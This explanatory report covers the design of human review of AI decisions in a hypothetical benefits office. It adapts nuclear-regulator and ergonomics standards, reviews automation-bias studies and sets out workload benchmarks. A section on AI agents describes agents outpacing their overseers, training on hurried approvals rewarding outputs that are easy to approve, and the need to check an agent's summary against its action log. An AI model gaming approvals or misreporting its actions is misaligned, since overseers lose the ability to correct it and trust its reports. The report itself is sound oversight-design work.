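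In functional requirements analysis and function allocation, the applicant lists the functions that keep the plant safe and decides how far to automate each one. Automation suits actions that must happen very quickly, very precisely or repeatedly. People should keep functions that need knowledge and judgement, plus some others to help them stay aware of the situation and avoid boredom. The allocation must also include the duties of monitoring automatic functions, noticing when they degrade and taking over. The NRC expects the applicant to consider all of a person's functions together, because functions that are reasonable individually may be unreasonable in combination.

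In the task analysis, the applicant writes out what the person does in each task, what information and controls it takes, how long it lasts, how many people it needs and what they must know. The analysis has to include monitoring automation and spotting its failure. For the actions that matter most to safety, the applicant uses the plant's behaviour to work out the time available and the sequence of steps, including diagnosis, to work out the time required, then adds a margin to the time required.

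*Staffing and qualifications.* The applicant groups tasks into jobs and assigns the jobs to positions. A first staffing figure may come from older plants or from a target for cutting staff, but the applicant must revise it as the other analyses come in. Under this rule, the benefits office would have to check a figure such as its mistaken five minutes, taken from the old average over all claims, against the task analysis.

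*Treatment of important human actions.* The applicant uses risk models and accident analyses to find the human actions that matter most to safety, then shows how the design, procedures and training make errors in those actions less likely and easier to correct. In an office, these actions would include stopping a family's only income but not correcting a misspelt street name.

*Human-system interface design.* The applicant turns the requirements from the earlier analyses into alarms, displays and controls. It uses a style guide to keep them consistent and runs tests during the design process to compare different designs.

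*Procedure development.* Written procedures must be accurate, easy to use and shown to work in simulation. Emergency procedures must start from symptoms, so that operators can respond to what the instruments show before they know the cause.

*Training programme development.* The applicant bases learning objectives on the task analysis and revises the course according to how trained people perform on the job. Operators also learn how and why the plant's instruments and control systems can fail.

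Verification comes first and is done on paper. It checks that every task has the information it needs and that every display follows the guidelines. Displays that no task needs also count as defects, because they are clutter. For validation, crews then run the whole system in a simulator. The validation team must not include anyone who worked on the design. The participants must be real operators, and the applicant may not pick crews because they are good. The scenarios must include heavy workload, sudden jumps in workload and, as far as possible, fatigue. They must not lean towards "textbook" accidents or cases that the applicant expects to go well. The NRC requires the detailed scenarios and pass/fail measures, and does not accept a promise to write them later.

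*Design implementation.* The applicant shows that the plant as built matches the design that passed the tests, and that staff have support during any change.

Human performance monitoring requires the operator of the plant to keep checking, after start-up, that the conclusions of the simulator tests still hold and that later changes have not reduced safety.

Under the AI Act, the provider designs the system and the deployer staffs it, so neither has to carry out the whole sequence of analysing functions, tasks and jobs and then testing the result. The nuclear industry has the same split to a degree, because vendors write generic technical guidelines and utilities write the actual procedures. The NRC holds the applicant responsible for the whole programme, including checking that its subcontractors comply. An office that buys software could copy this by putting human-factors requirements in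 the contract.

### Which of these documents are binding

| Document | Force | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 6385, ISO 9241-210, ISO 10075, ISO 11064, ANSI/HFES 400 | Voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract, law or regulator requires it |
| IEC 62366-1 | Voluntary, but a common way for manufacturers to show regulators that they have dealt with use errors | In practice, makers of medical devices |
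| ISO/TR 9241-810 | Technical report without requirements | Nobody |
| NUREG-0711 | Guidance for NRC's reviewers | In practice, applicants for US reactor licences and approvals |
| US nuclear regulations | Binding law | Reactor applicants and licensees |

NUREG-0711 is guidance that gets its authority from federal regulation. Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, in section 50.34(f)(2)(iii), requires a control room that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles, and NRC staff use NUREG-0711 to decide whether an applicant has met that rule. Other sections of Title 10 set requirements for staffing, training and simulators, limit working hours, and require breaks and days off. An applicant can depart from the guidance but then has to persuade the reviewers. O'Hara and colleagues note that NRC has ways of evaluating methods that the guidance does not cover.

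None of this binds a benefits office. The case for using the older standards there has to rest on their merits.

### The argument for carrying the standards over

The argument has three steps.

1. Checking AI output is supervisory work. A person watches an automatic system, judges what it does and steps in when it fails.
2. The limits that the standards protect, such as attention, memory and speed of judgement, belong to people and do not depend on the machine.
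3. The methods in the standards therefore apply to checking AI output.

O'Hara and colleagues say that most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidelines are generally applicable or easy to adapt to other industrial systems. They wrote the guidance, so they are not neutral, but they can point to earlier NRC criteria that were later included in ISO 11064 and a US Federal Aviation Administration standard. Those standards cover control centres and air traffic equipment, though, and an office that reviews written decisions has less in common with a reactor than either.

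The conclusion also requires that someone can supply the method's inputs. Without them, a method is unusable even if it suits the people and the type of work. Task analysis, for example, needs a list of tasks and of the ways they go wrong.

### Checking as supervisory work

Operators in modern plants do much the same job as someone overseeing an AI system. O'Hara and colleagues describe the operator's role as moving towards supervisory control of automation, intelligent agents and support systems. In operation by exception, one of the NRC's levels of automation, the system runs on its own except in situations that its designers have defined in advance. This fits the benefits office well, where those situations are the referred claims.

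A clerk who opens a referred claim, however, is closer to a judge or a factory inspector than to a plant operator, because the claim does not change while the clerk decides. Plant operators also find out whether they were right. For each main function, NRC wants the applicant to identify a reading that shows the function is achieving its purpose, such as the water level in the reactor returning to normal. A wrongly refused claim produces no such reading, and the clerk may not learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals.

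The fit is better for the supervisor in the same office who gets an alert when refusals double. That person tracks a changing state, has to diagnose a cause and may need to stop the system. The claim that AI review is supervisory work is therefore strong for continuous monitoring and responding to alerts, but only partly true of approving decisions in advance. Measures of situation awareness, which compare what operators believe about the plant with its actual condition, would suit the supervisor but be of little use for assessing a clerk. For clerks, standards on task design, such as ISO 6385, and research on inspection are better guides.

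### Human limits, old and new

The best-supported part of the argument for applying older standards to AI is that people who review AI outputs tire, lose vigilance and run out of working memory like everyone else. The overload of Poland's job advisers was the kind of problem that ISO 10075, the standard on mental workload, covers whatever the technology.

The older standards may not list all the limits that matter for AI. Unlike a valve, an AI system can justify its output in fluent sentences. CEN warns in its report that interaction with the new systems can become a relationship and their interface a personality, and that ergonomists will have to move into areas of psychology and sociology that few of them deal with. A designer who checked only screen legibility and shift length would not notice if a reviewer trusted a well-written justification more than the evidence deserved. Vatn and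 Myklebust (2026) point out in *Human factors in the age of AI* that an explanation of how a system reached its decision can also be technically available and still make no sense to the person who has to use it.

The NRC's procedures are also written for licensed operators with simulator training, while an office may assign AI review to whoever is free. The standards' protections are therefore likely to be too weak for such an office, which is a reason to treat them as a minimum rather than discard them.

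### Failures that nobody can list

The most serious objection is that the range of situations a reviewer will face is harder to define for AI than for a nuclear plant. A plant has a known range of operating conditions, from start-up and full power to shutdown and severe accidents, and its designers decide in advance which alarms exist. NRC can therefore tell an applicant to choose tasks that represent the whole range. An AI system that drafts letters or gives advice can produce an unlimited variety of outputs, and it may be wrong without any alarm. If an analyst listed only the failures seen so far, reviewers would learn to look for those and be unprepared for others.

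Defenders of the nuclear approach can reply that the NRC never assumed a complete list. It requires tests of "knowledge-based" tasks, where detailed procedures do not settle what to do. Its example is a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors have also failed. The main sign of the rupture is missing, and the small changes in pressure and water level could have other causes, so operators have to reason from their understanding of the plant. A confident but wrong AI output puts a reviewer in a similar position.

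Water that leaks through a broken tube has to go somewhere, so the instruments that still work will show some trace of it, but a wrong refusal letter can look exactly like a correct one. The only trace of the error may be in a document that the reviewer has no reason to open. The task analysis for AI review therefore has to specify an independent source for checking the output, such as the tax record or the claimant's original form. Without one, better screens and shorter shifts will not enable the reviewer to find the error.

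The reply works best where the output is narrow. The law sets the conditions for a benefit, so an analyst can list the ways a decision can be wrong without knowing anything about the model: the wrong income, the wrong household, the wrong period, or a rule applied to someone it does not cover. Whatever goes wrong inside the system, any wrong decision it produces must either be one of these or contradict the rules. An AI agent that can send emails, change files and buy things can go wrong in too many ways for a short list. The older methods would help organise its supervision, but a task analysis of it will always have gaps.

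### Systems that change after the test

Vatn and Myklebust argue that developers of rule-based software could test it with users until it was ready and then release it, but a machine-learning system that its developers keep retraining has no such clear endpoint. They conclude that AI specialists, users and domain experts have to keep working together for as long as the system is in use. In May 2026 they also called the lack of human-factors standards for AI an unresolved gap. The European draft prEN 18229-3 may narrow that gap if its final text is firm enough.

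Most elements of the NRC's human-factors review include extra criteria for plant modifications, and an applicant must review its analyses again when a modification affects them. It must also repeat the simulator validation when a change alters people's tasks, makes them more demanding, or affects screens and procedures in ways that could degrade performance. Minor changes may not need a new validation. An office could treat each software update as a modification and decide in the same way whether it needs a new validation.

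It is hard to tell which updates are minor. Engineers who replace a control panel know that they have changed the operators' work. Retraining an AI system, however, can leave the clerk's screen and instructions the same while the system stops making one kind of mistake and starts making another. Under NRC's criteria, this could look like no change to the human task, but reviewers would now look for errors in the wrong places out of habit. The supplier would have to announce each update, and the office would have to compare the system's errors before and after it. If the office repeated the test with 290 planted claims after each monthly update, reviewers would spend about 290 hours a year on it, not counting the work of preparing new faults.

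ANSI/HFES 400 only partly addresses AI systems that are retrained after deployment. Vatn and Myklebust recommend it as a standard that people can use now, and its highest level, 9, requires continued monitoring. But a project that reaches level 9 is assumed to stay there. After a major retraining, a sensible team would return the system to level 7, where representative users have to test it again.

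### What an office can borrow

The design process carries over with the fewest changes. An office can review past experience, decide which functions to automate, analyse the remaining tasks, derive jobs from them and test the result with people who had no part in the design. ISO 10075's distinction between stress and strain and its requirements for measuring workload apply to any mental work. An office that uses the process or the ISO standard produces its own figures for the cases it handles.

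NRC's comparison of time available with time required can be applied to AI without using any figures from nuclear plants. Suppose the benefits office discovers at 3 p.m. that the system has been misreading a new version of the income form since 9 a.m. It has decided 960 claims in that time without anyone reading them, and the letters go out at 6 p.m., so the time available is three hours. If staff can search for the form and hold the affected letters, the job might take one hour, which leaves a comfortable margin. If they have to open every claim and spend a minute looking for the form, the work takes 16 hours, and six people would need 2 hours and 40 minutes to finish it. The office therefore needs a search and hold function more than it needs extra staff.

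Numerical limits carry over less well. Limits on alarm rates come from work with industrial alarms, and the minimum crews in nuclear regulations apply to particular types of plant. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching may be too strict for a claims clerk, who always has something to do, and it does not address the clerk's main weakness, which is agreeing too readily with the AI. An office can use such numbers to decide what to measure, but copying them into a rota would give a false sense of precision.

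Fixed procedures also transfer badly, though how badly depends on the type of error. The NRC distinguishes errors in following rules, where a person picks the wrong rule or applies it incorrectly, from errors of judgement and analysis in unfamiliar situations. A checklist helps with errors in following rules but can do harm in unfamiliar situations, because reviewers who have completed every item may feel that they have finished checking. The symptom-based form of the nuclear emergency procedure is the better model. For example, a clerk could be instructed to open both the income declaration and the tax record if they disagree, before looking at the system's proposal. That instruction remains useful after the system is updated, because it depends on what the clerk can see and not on why the system made the mistake.

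Anyone who borrows NRC's validation tests also takes on their unresolved questions. In 2012 O'Hara and colleagues listed questions for a fourth revision of NUREG-0711 to address, including how to obtain a representative sample of operators, how the performance measures relate to safety and how to set the pass mark. They tentatively expected that revision in 2013. On NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)* page, last updated in April 2025, the third revision was still the newest. The benefits office can therefore copy the design of the test, with independent testers, ordinary clerks and difficult cases, but it will have to decide what share of the planted faults must be caught to pass.

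## Designing a review workflow step by step

The benefits office's designer can reduce the sequence in the nuclear regulator's review (NUREG-0711) to seven steps. At each step, the designer makes a design choice and records the reason, so that an auditor can later see why one decision waits for a clerk and another does not. The office's figures are still invented.

### Step 1: the harms and the time left to prevent them

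The designer lists every kind of output the system produces, the harm a wrong one would do and the moment that harm begins.

| Output | Harm if it is wrong | Takes effect | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a new claim | A household has no income | When letters leave at 6 p.m. | Nine hours after a 9 a.m. decision, five minutes after one at 5.55 p.m. |
| Stop to a running payment | The claimant can't pay the rent | At the weekly payment run | Up to a week |
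| Grant of too much money | The claimant owes a debt later | At the weekly payment run | Up to a week, and the office can correct later payments |
| Email asking for missing documents | Private details reach the wrong person | At once | None |

The designer then estimates how long a person needs to intervene. If an alert takes one minute to reach a clerk, who needs three minutes to read the file, five to decide and one to hold the letter, the total is ten minutes. The clerk can then stop a wrong refusal made at 9 a.m. but not one made at 5.55 p.m. The office can fix this by sending decisions made after 4 p.m. with the next day's letters. Some claimants then wait a day longer, but the clerk always has at least two hours.

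The email is harder to handle because nobody can recall it. Suppose a claimant has fled a violent partner whose address is still on the file, and the system writes to both of them, quoting the claimant's new address. A faster alert would only let the clerk find out sooner. When a harm arrives faster than a person can act, the designer has to replace intervention with a safeguard that works beforehand. A clerk could approve such emails, the system could hold them for an hour, or a fixed rule could limit the system to addresses that the claimant has confirmed. Undoing an action can replace intervention only where the harm is reversible. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, often faster than people can follow.

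Langer and colleagues report on a seminar where a working group discussed a fleet of self-driving vehicles with one remote supervisor. The vehicle makes the time-critical decisions, and the supervisor makes the slower ones that the vehicle passes on, such as choosing a route or calling a task force. For each output, the benefits office records the time available for review, the time needed and, if there isn't enough time, the safeguard used in place of a person.

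### Step 2: dividing the work between system and clerk

A Los Angeles court has much the same problem as the benefits office. Its staff have about four minutes to check each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. A creditor can win a default judgment when the person it sues does not respond. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students rechecked 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have rejected 4% outright, reduced the amount in 10% and required corrections in 32%. The rechecks took 14.1 minutes on average.

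The researchers then used a language model to build an assistant that judges each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes from the file. In an experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those who had it judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly, a relative gain of 6.0%, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

The gain varied greatly by task. The assistant cut errors by 62% when students had to confirm what the debtor owed at the time the original lender wrote off the debt, a figure that can appear anywhere in some 55 pages of filings. When they only had to compare the amount requested with the amount in the original complaint, accuracy went from 90% to 91%. Worledge and colleagues suggest giving AI the tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than they can find it.

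In the benefits office, the system would therefore collect the payslips, add up the income and mark the dates that conflict. The clerk would decide whether to believe a claimant who has no papers. The EDPS warns that dividing the tasks this way is not enough. Boeing assumed that an automatic system on its 737 MAX would make routine adjustments while pilots dealt with anything unusual, but the pilots had too little training to override it when it pushed the nose down. So the designer records who does each task and how the other party will notice when it goes wrong.

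### Step 3: choosing the form of oversight for each output

The office can use the table from the first step to choose the type of oversight for most decisions. The 40 claims referred each hour stay under prior approval. The office also requires prior approval for any decision to stop a running payment, because a mistake there takes away money a household already depends on, and for emails to unconfirmed addresses. The other refusals get alert-triggered intervention, so a supervisor can hold that day's letters if refusals double. Grants get retrospective review of a sample, since the office can correct most errors at the next payment.

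Continuous monitoring adds little here. The 160 unread decisions an hour come to one every 22.5 seconds, and nobody can check a claim in that time. An employee watching them would not notice a flood of refusals before the alert went off. Which claims the system should refer is a separate question that depends on how well it can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. At this step the designer records the form of oversight for each output and the harm the office accepts by not choosing a stricter one.

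### Step 4: what the reviewer sees

#### Judging before or after the system's answer

Most software shows the AI's proposal together with the case, as did the mammogram experiment that the EDPS described. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and gave only correct suggestions in the first ten cases to win the readers' trust, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a real product. Still, an office can't rely on experience alone to protect its clerks from wrong suggestions.

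Alternatively, reviewers can commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups, two of which saw AI advice on 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the advice was wrong. When it was wrong, the trainees who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer. When it was right, they had 0.82 times the odds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

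Whether judging first improves accuracy therefore depends on how often the system errs. Suppose that clerks who see the proposal first decide 60% of claims correctly when it is wrong and 80% when it is right. Based on Yan's odds ratios, judging first would change these figures to about 74% and 77%. The 14-point gain on wrong proposals outweighs the loss of about 3 points on right ones when the system errs in more than roughly 19% of cases. If the small loss is only noise, judging first helps at any error rate.

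The system errs most on the referred claims. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking AI at Google DeepMind that was right on 87.7% of sentences overall but on only 60.5% of those where its confidence was low. An office whose system is similarly inaccurate on referred claims should have clerks judge those claims before they see its answer.

Other experiments show drawbacks to having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice. Lungren and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that radiology readers who first recorded a provisional answer agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They took no longer per case, which answers the most obvious objection, that judging first slows reviewers down. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), experts who judge first tend to use AI advice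 less, even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

Making the AI's advice optional is a weaker measure. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer. They did so in about a quarter of trials, and then followed it more readily than advice that appeared automatically. But they missed out on correct advice in the other trials, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

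#### Explanations, evidence and the system's own summary

Explanations can make reviewers more likely to accept an AI's recommendations blindly. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's explanation help human raters. Ten groups of paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of a fact-checking AI's work. On the 280 sentences where that AI had low confidence, unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement.

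| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below unassisted raters |

The full explanation was the most persuasive, which helped only when the AI was right. Students in the court experiment saw verdicts as well as quotations and still benefited, although they accepted some wrong verdicts that unassisted students got right. The results are compatible because the court's assistant was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, whereas Jain's raters worked on sentences that were hard for the AI. The benefits office's referred claims are more like those sentences, so its screen should show the evidence but hide the verdict until the clerk has decided.

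*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies, describes an experiment in which clinicians agreed more with instructions than with neutral information. So instead of "refuse", the system could show "The form gives €900 for March and the tax record gives €1,450", which leaves the clerk something to work out. The review also describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses in general but worsened them when the AI was highly certain. The office could therefore use the system's confidence to choose which claims to refer, without showing it to the clerk.

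Reviewers can't independently check an AI system using only the evidence it selects. The court's assistant guards against invented quotations by having the model pick passages first. A program then discards any passage it can't find in the original documents before the model writes its explanation. This doesn't help with a document that the model overlooked, so the clerk needs the whole file, and the independent record used for checking has to reach the screen without passing through the AI.

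The best display may also change with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, Jain and colleagues found that unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer helped on the hard sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. The designer should record which version of the screen the clerks use and when to compare it again with an unassisted version.

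#### Prompts that force deliberation

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Examples include recording a provisional decision, having to request the advice, and answering a question such as which assumption an approval rests on. The evidence favours recording a provisional decision. Kokje's participants only had to press a key to see the advice, and they gained nothing overall.

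Forcing designs can fail through repetition, because a clerk who answers the same question 80 times a day will soon have a standard answer. The office could ask the question only for decisions that stop a running payment, and ask for a detail that the clerk can find only in the file, such as the date and source of the latest proof of income. An auditor can also check a typed date later.

#### One reviewer or two

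The EDPS describes two ways to have a second person check a decision. In sequential review, the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, each reviewer decides without knowing the other's answer. Sequential review suits cases with time for reflection and makes it clear who is accountable, but the second reviewer may rely on the first decision, just as a reviewer may rely on an AI's proposal.

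Parallel reviewers tend to miss the same cases, which reduces the gain from adding a second one. If each reviewer caught 75% of faulty claims and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 6.25%, so together they would catch about 94%. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote among an average of 5.5 raters per sentence, accuracy rose from 75.1% for single raters to 80.6%. Five raters with unrelated mistakes would have reached about 90%. These figures are for a group vote and do not measure what one extra reviewer adds, but they suggest that the office should expect much less than 94%.

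Two reviewers also block more correct decisions than one. If each independently objects to 10% of correct decisions and either can block a decision, 19% of the correct ones are blocked. Since the second reviewer doubles the review work, the office might limit parallel review to decisions that stop an ongoing payment.

The seriousness of the decision is the safer trigger for calling in a second reviewer. If the workflow called one in only when the clerk disagreed with the system, disagreeing would be slower than agreeing, and clerks would learn to agree. Nor can the workflow leave the choice to the clerk, since Lungren and colleagues found that readers who had judged first were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

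### When the system is an agent

If the office replaces its software with an AI agent that writes to employers, updates records and schedules payments, a single claim might involve 20 actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way developers and deployers now handle agents damages human oversight.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone has to judge an agent's actions as it works, because testers cannot list every possible sequence of actions in advance and checking the final output misses some errors. That person is usually the user, who also has a job to finish. The agent produces plans, messages and reports faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for permission, until people approve out of habit. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they also lose skill for lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight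 degrades the overseer". They add that if developers count approvals as a sign of success when training the agent, a tired reviewer's quick approval rewards outputs that are easy to approve, which creates a feedback loop.

They propose six groups of supports.

- Friction at important moments includes deciding before seeing the agent's recommendation and verifying an action explicitly before the agent goes on.
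- Decision design saves attention for what needs judgement. The office could let the agent read any record but never change bank details without approval. A clerk would review all the changes to one claim together instead of answering 20 separate prompts.
- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs of careless review, such as shorter reviews with the same approval rate or missed errors that the office planted. It also compares the agent's summary with the log of what it did.
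- Training keeps up the skill of doing the task without AI.
- Scheduling provides breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts for long-running work.
- Role design gives oversight to people who know the subject, who don't gain from an approval and whose targets don't discourage scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The second is that better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that no interface can fix a shift that is too long. The third is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this hasn't been demonstrated, and that training AI on people's preferences can reward the wrong behaviour because people often prefer agreeable answers.

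Experiments such as the mammogram study support the claim that people follow wrong advice. The evidence that overseeing AI wears down skill over time is weaker and comes more from users' own reports and from studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. Jain's raters got better at checking between rounds, but this was over a much shorter period than a career, and they were still judging each sentence themselves. Skill probably suffers most when reviewers stop doing the underlying work, which is another reason for clerks to decide first. Several of the supports for reviewers, including a measure of whether they ask for more information as stakes rise, are new proposals. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to rate them.

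### Step 5: authority, escalation and the safe state

The designer now decides who may do what. In the benefits office, any clerk can reject a proposal or hold a claim, a supervisor can stop one type of output, and only the head of the office can restart it. Stopping should be easier than restarting, because stopping needlessly usually does less harm than leaving a faulty system running. A referral needs to include enough information to act on. The working group on self-driving vehicles wanted a vehicle's supervisor to know where it is, why it requested help and what the options are. For a claim, that means showing the two conflicting records and the decisions the law allows.

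Langer and colleagues report that a group discussing job-matching software found it hard to define a safe state for systems that do not run in real time. The same problem arises in the benefits office, where queuing new claims for staff avoids wrong refusals but leaves claimants without money while they wait. The office therefore needs a time limit. After two days, for instance, it could make a provisional payment to anyone who has declared hardship. Existing payments would continue at the last amount a staff member confirmed.

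#### A reviewer who may reject but pays for delay

Suppose a clerk has full authority to reject proposals, but the manager expects 12 claims an hour and marks down anyone who falls behind. Confirming a proposal takes four minutes. Rejecting one takes 15, because the clerk has to recalculate the benefit and write reasons. The system is wrong on 20% of the referred claims. A clerk who rejects every wrong proposal spends 6.2 minutes on the average claim and finishes fewer than ten an hour. To reach 12, the clerk can reject at most one claim in 11, or about 9%, and so has to let more than half of the errors through even after spotting them all.

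The office would have a record of competent, authorised reviewers, as Robodebt's managers did, but most of the errors would get through the review. Telling clerks to put accuracy first would probably not be enough. The EDPS cites experiments in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company stated those interests or only implied them.

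A manager can fairly object that delay harms claimants too, and that without a target some clerks would take far too long. Any time target should then apply to the queue as a whole, with the manager who staffs it responsible for meeting it, since clerks control neither the number of claims nor how many of them are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight instead. If the office still wants to measure output, it can count each rejection as 15 minutes of work. Some clerks might then reject too much, so a colleague should also check a sample of rejections. To measure how much a target harms review, the office can plant the same known errors in weeks with and without the target and compare how many the clerks catch.

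### Step 6: the overload rule

Reviewers will sometimes get more claims than they can handle. Three clerks taking five minutes a claim can review 36 claims an hour, but the system refers 40. The queue grows by four claims an hour, so after six hours it holds 24, or 40 minutes' work for all three clerks.

The overload rule sets out in advance what to do when clerks have more claims than they can review. It needs a trigger that doesn't depend on a tired clerk asking for help, such as a claim having waited two hours. The supervisor first brings in other trained staff, then pauses work on less urgent claims, and finally tells claimants that their decisions will be late. The number of clerks needed to keep overload rare is calculated separately.

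The rule also has to state that clerks may not shorten the review, that the supervisor may not set the system to refer fewer claims for the day, and that the software may not confirm a proposal because time has run out. In the court experiment, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied after ten minutes. That did no harm in a study, but in a working office the same default would confirm proposals that clerks had not finished reviewing whenever there was a backlog. The EDPS notes, citing research on aviation, that time pressure strengthens automation bias, so clerks are more likely to accept a wrong proposal when they review in a rush.

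The designer records the trigger for declaring an overload, who can declare one and the order of responses. The office records each overload and how long it lasted. Frequent overloads mean the office has too few staff or refers too many claims.

### Step 7: testing with real users

The court experiment is a useful model for the final test. Participants first had 80 minutes of training that a court attorney had helped design. The researchers then assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms, on cases that had not been used to build it. They treated the majority verdict of three trained annotators as the correct answer. They also swapped the defendants' names for others that suggest a different race or gender, and the assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The office could run the same check by swapping its claimants' names.

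It would also need to fix two weaknesses. The students had ten minutes a case, while court staff have about four, so the office should test its own clerks at five minutes a claim with more claims waiting. The experiment also included few cases with serious faults. Each group did only 11 reviews of cases the court should have rejected outright, and students with the assistant got nine right while those without it got eight. The gain in overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the errors that matter most, and the office needs to plant far more faults of that kind.

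The test should compare whole workflows, such as one where the clerk sees the proposal immediately and one where the clerk decides before seeing it. The office should measure the share of errors caught, how long each decision takes, and how many correct proposals clerks reject, because a workflow that catches more errors by rejecting everything doubtful would only shift the harm to people with valid claims. The designer records the results with the software version and sets a date for the next test, moving it earlier if there is a major update.

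## How much checking a person can do well

Even in a well-designed workflow, reviewers miss faults when they have more cases than they can keep up with, when faults are so rare that reviewers stop expecting them, or when they have too little time to find what is wrong with a case.

A reviewer can have too much work, too few errors to find or too little time for each decision, and these problems often occur separately. A benefits clerk who handles 12 claims an hour, one in five of them wrong, has plenty of errors to find but no spare time. A colleague who reads a sample of last week's grants at a comfortable pace may go all day without finding an error. Someone with only one claim to decide still has too little time if the letters go out in two minutes. The remedies also differ. Hiring more clerks would shorten the queue of referred claims, but if the colleague shared the sample with a new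 recruit, each of them would find even fewer errors.

### Too many cases

Refineries and chemical plants have detailed benchmarks for how often a system may interrupt a person. An alarm in these plants signals a problem that requires the operator to act, so it is more like a referred claim than a phone notification. The benchmarks come from the international standard IEC 62682, the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, an industry guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The guide's fourth edition, issued in November 2024, covers the operator's response to alarms as well as the design of the system (EEMUA, 2024). The figures below follow the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide by a chemical engineering body that draws on the third edition of EEMUA 191.

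| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, plant stable | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Up to 2.5% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. In the guide's example, it starts when more than ten arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

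The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the process return to normal. The operator spends some of that time waiting for a temperature or pressure to respond. A clerk has no such pause, because the next claim is ready as soon as the last one is finished. Two claims in ten minutes is therefore a different workload from two alarms in ten minutes, although both rates equal 12 an hour.

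The benchmarks also rest on less evidence than their precision suggests. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the three documents treat 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, and their targets draw largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. That experience is useful, but it doesn't measure how many alarms operators mishandle at different alarm rates. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study of 37 consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, found that about a third had fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation and about another quarter had one to two. The target was therefore achievable, though most consoles missed it. Because the study surveyed alarm rates, it cannot show whether operators at the quieter consoles made fewer mistakes.

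The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to recalibrate the figures, since they suit large plants with central control rooms. In the benefits office, they are most relevant to the supervisor who receives alerts. If tracing the cause of an alert takes half an hour, one alert every ten minutes is far too many. The office should measure how long tracing takes and set its own target for the alert rate.

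Peak alarm rates may matter more than the average, because operators need alarms most when a plant is in trouble, and that is when most alarm systems fail. Alerts about an AI system can fail in a similar way. If a faulty update makes the system refuse hundreds of valid claims, an alert for each refusal would overwhelm the supervisor, while a single alert that refusals have doubled would point to the problem.

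#### Seventy per cent busy

For a clerk whose whole job is to decide claims, utilisation is a better measure than the number of interruptions. Utilisation is the share of a reviewer's time on duty spent on cases. Someone who works on cases for four hours of an eight-hour shift has a utilisation of 50%.

The usual workload ceiling of about 70% comes from research on people who supervise several automated vehicles, including Cummings and Guerlain (2007), *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that several studies found significantly worse performance above that level. Cummings, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations*, also advise against long periods below 30%, when operators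 become bored and distracted.

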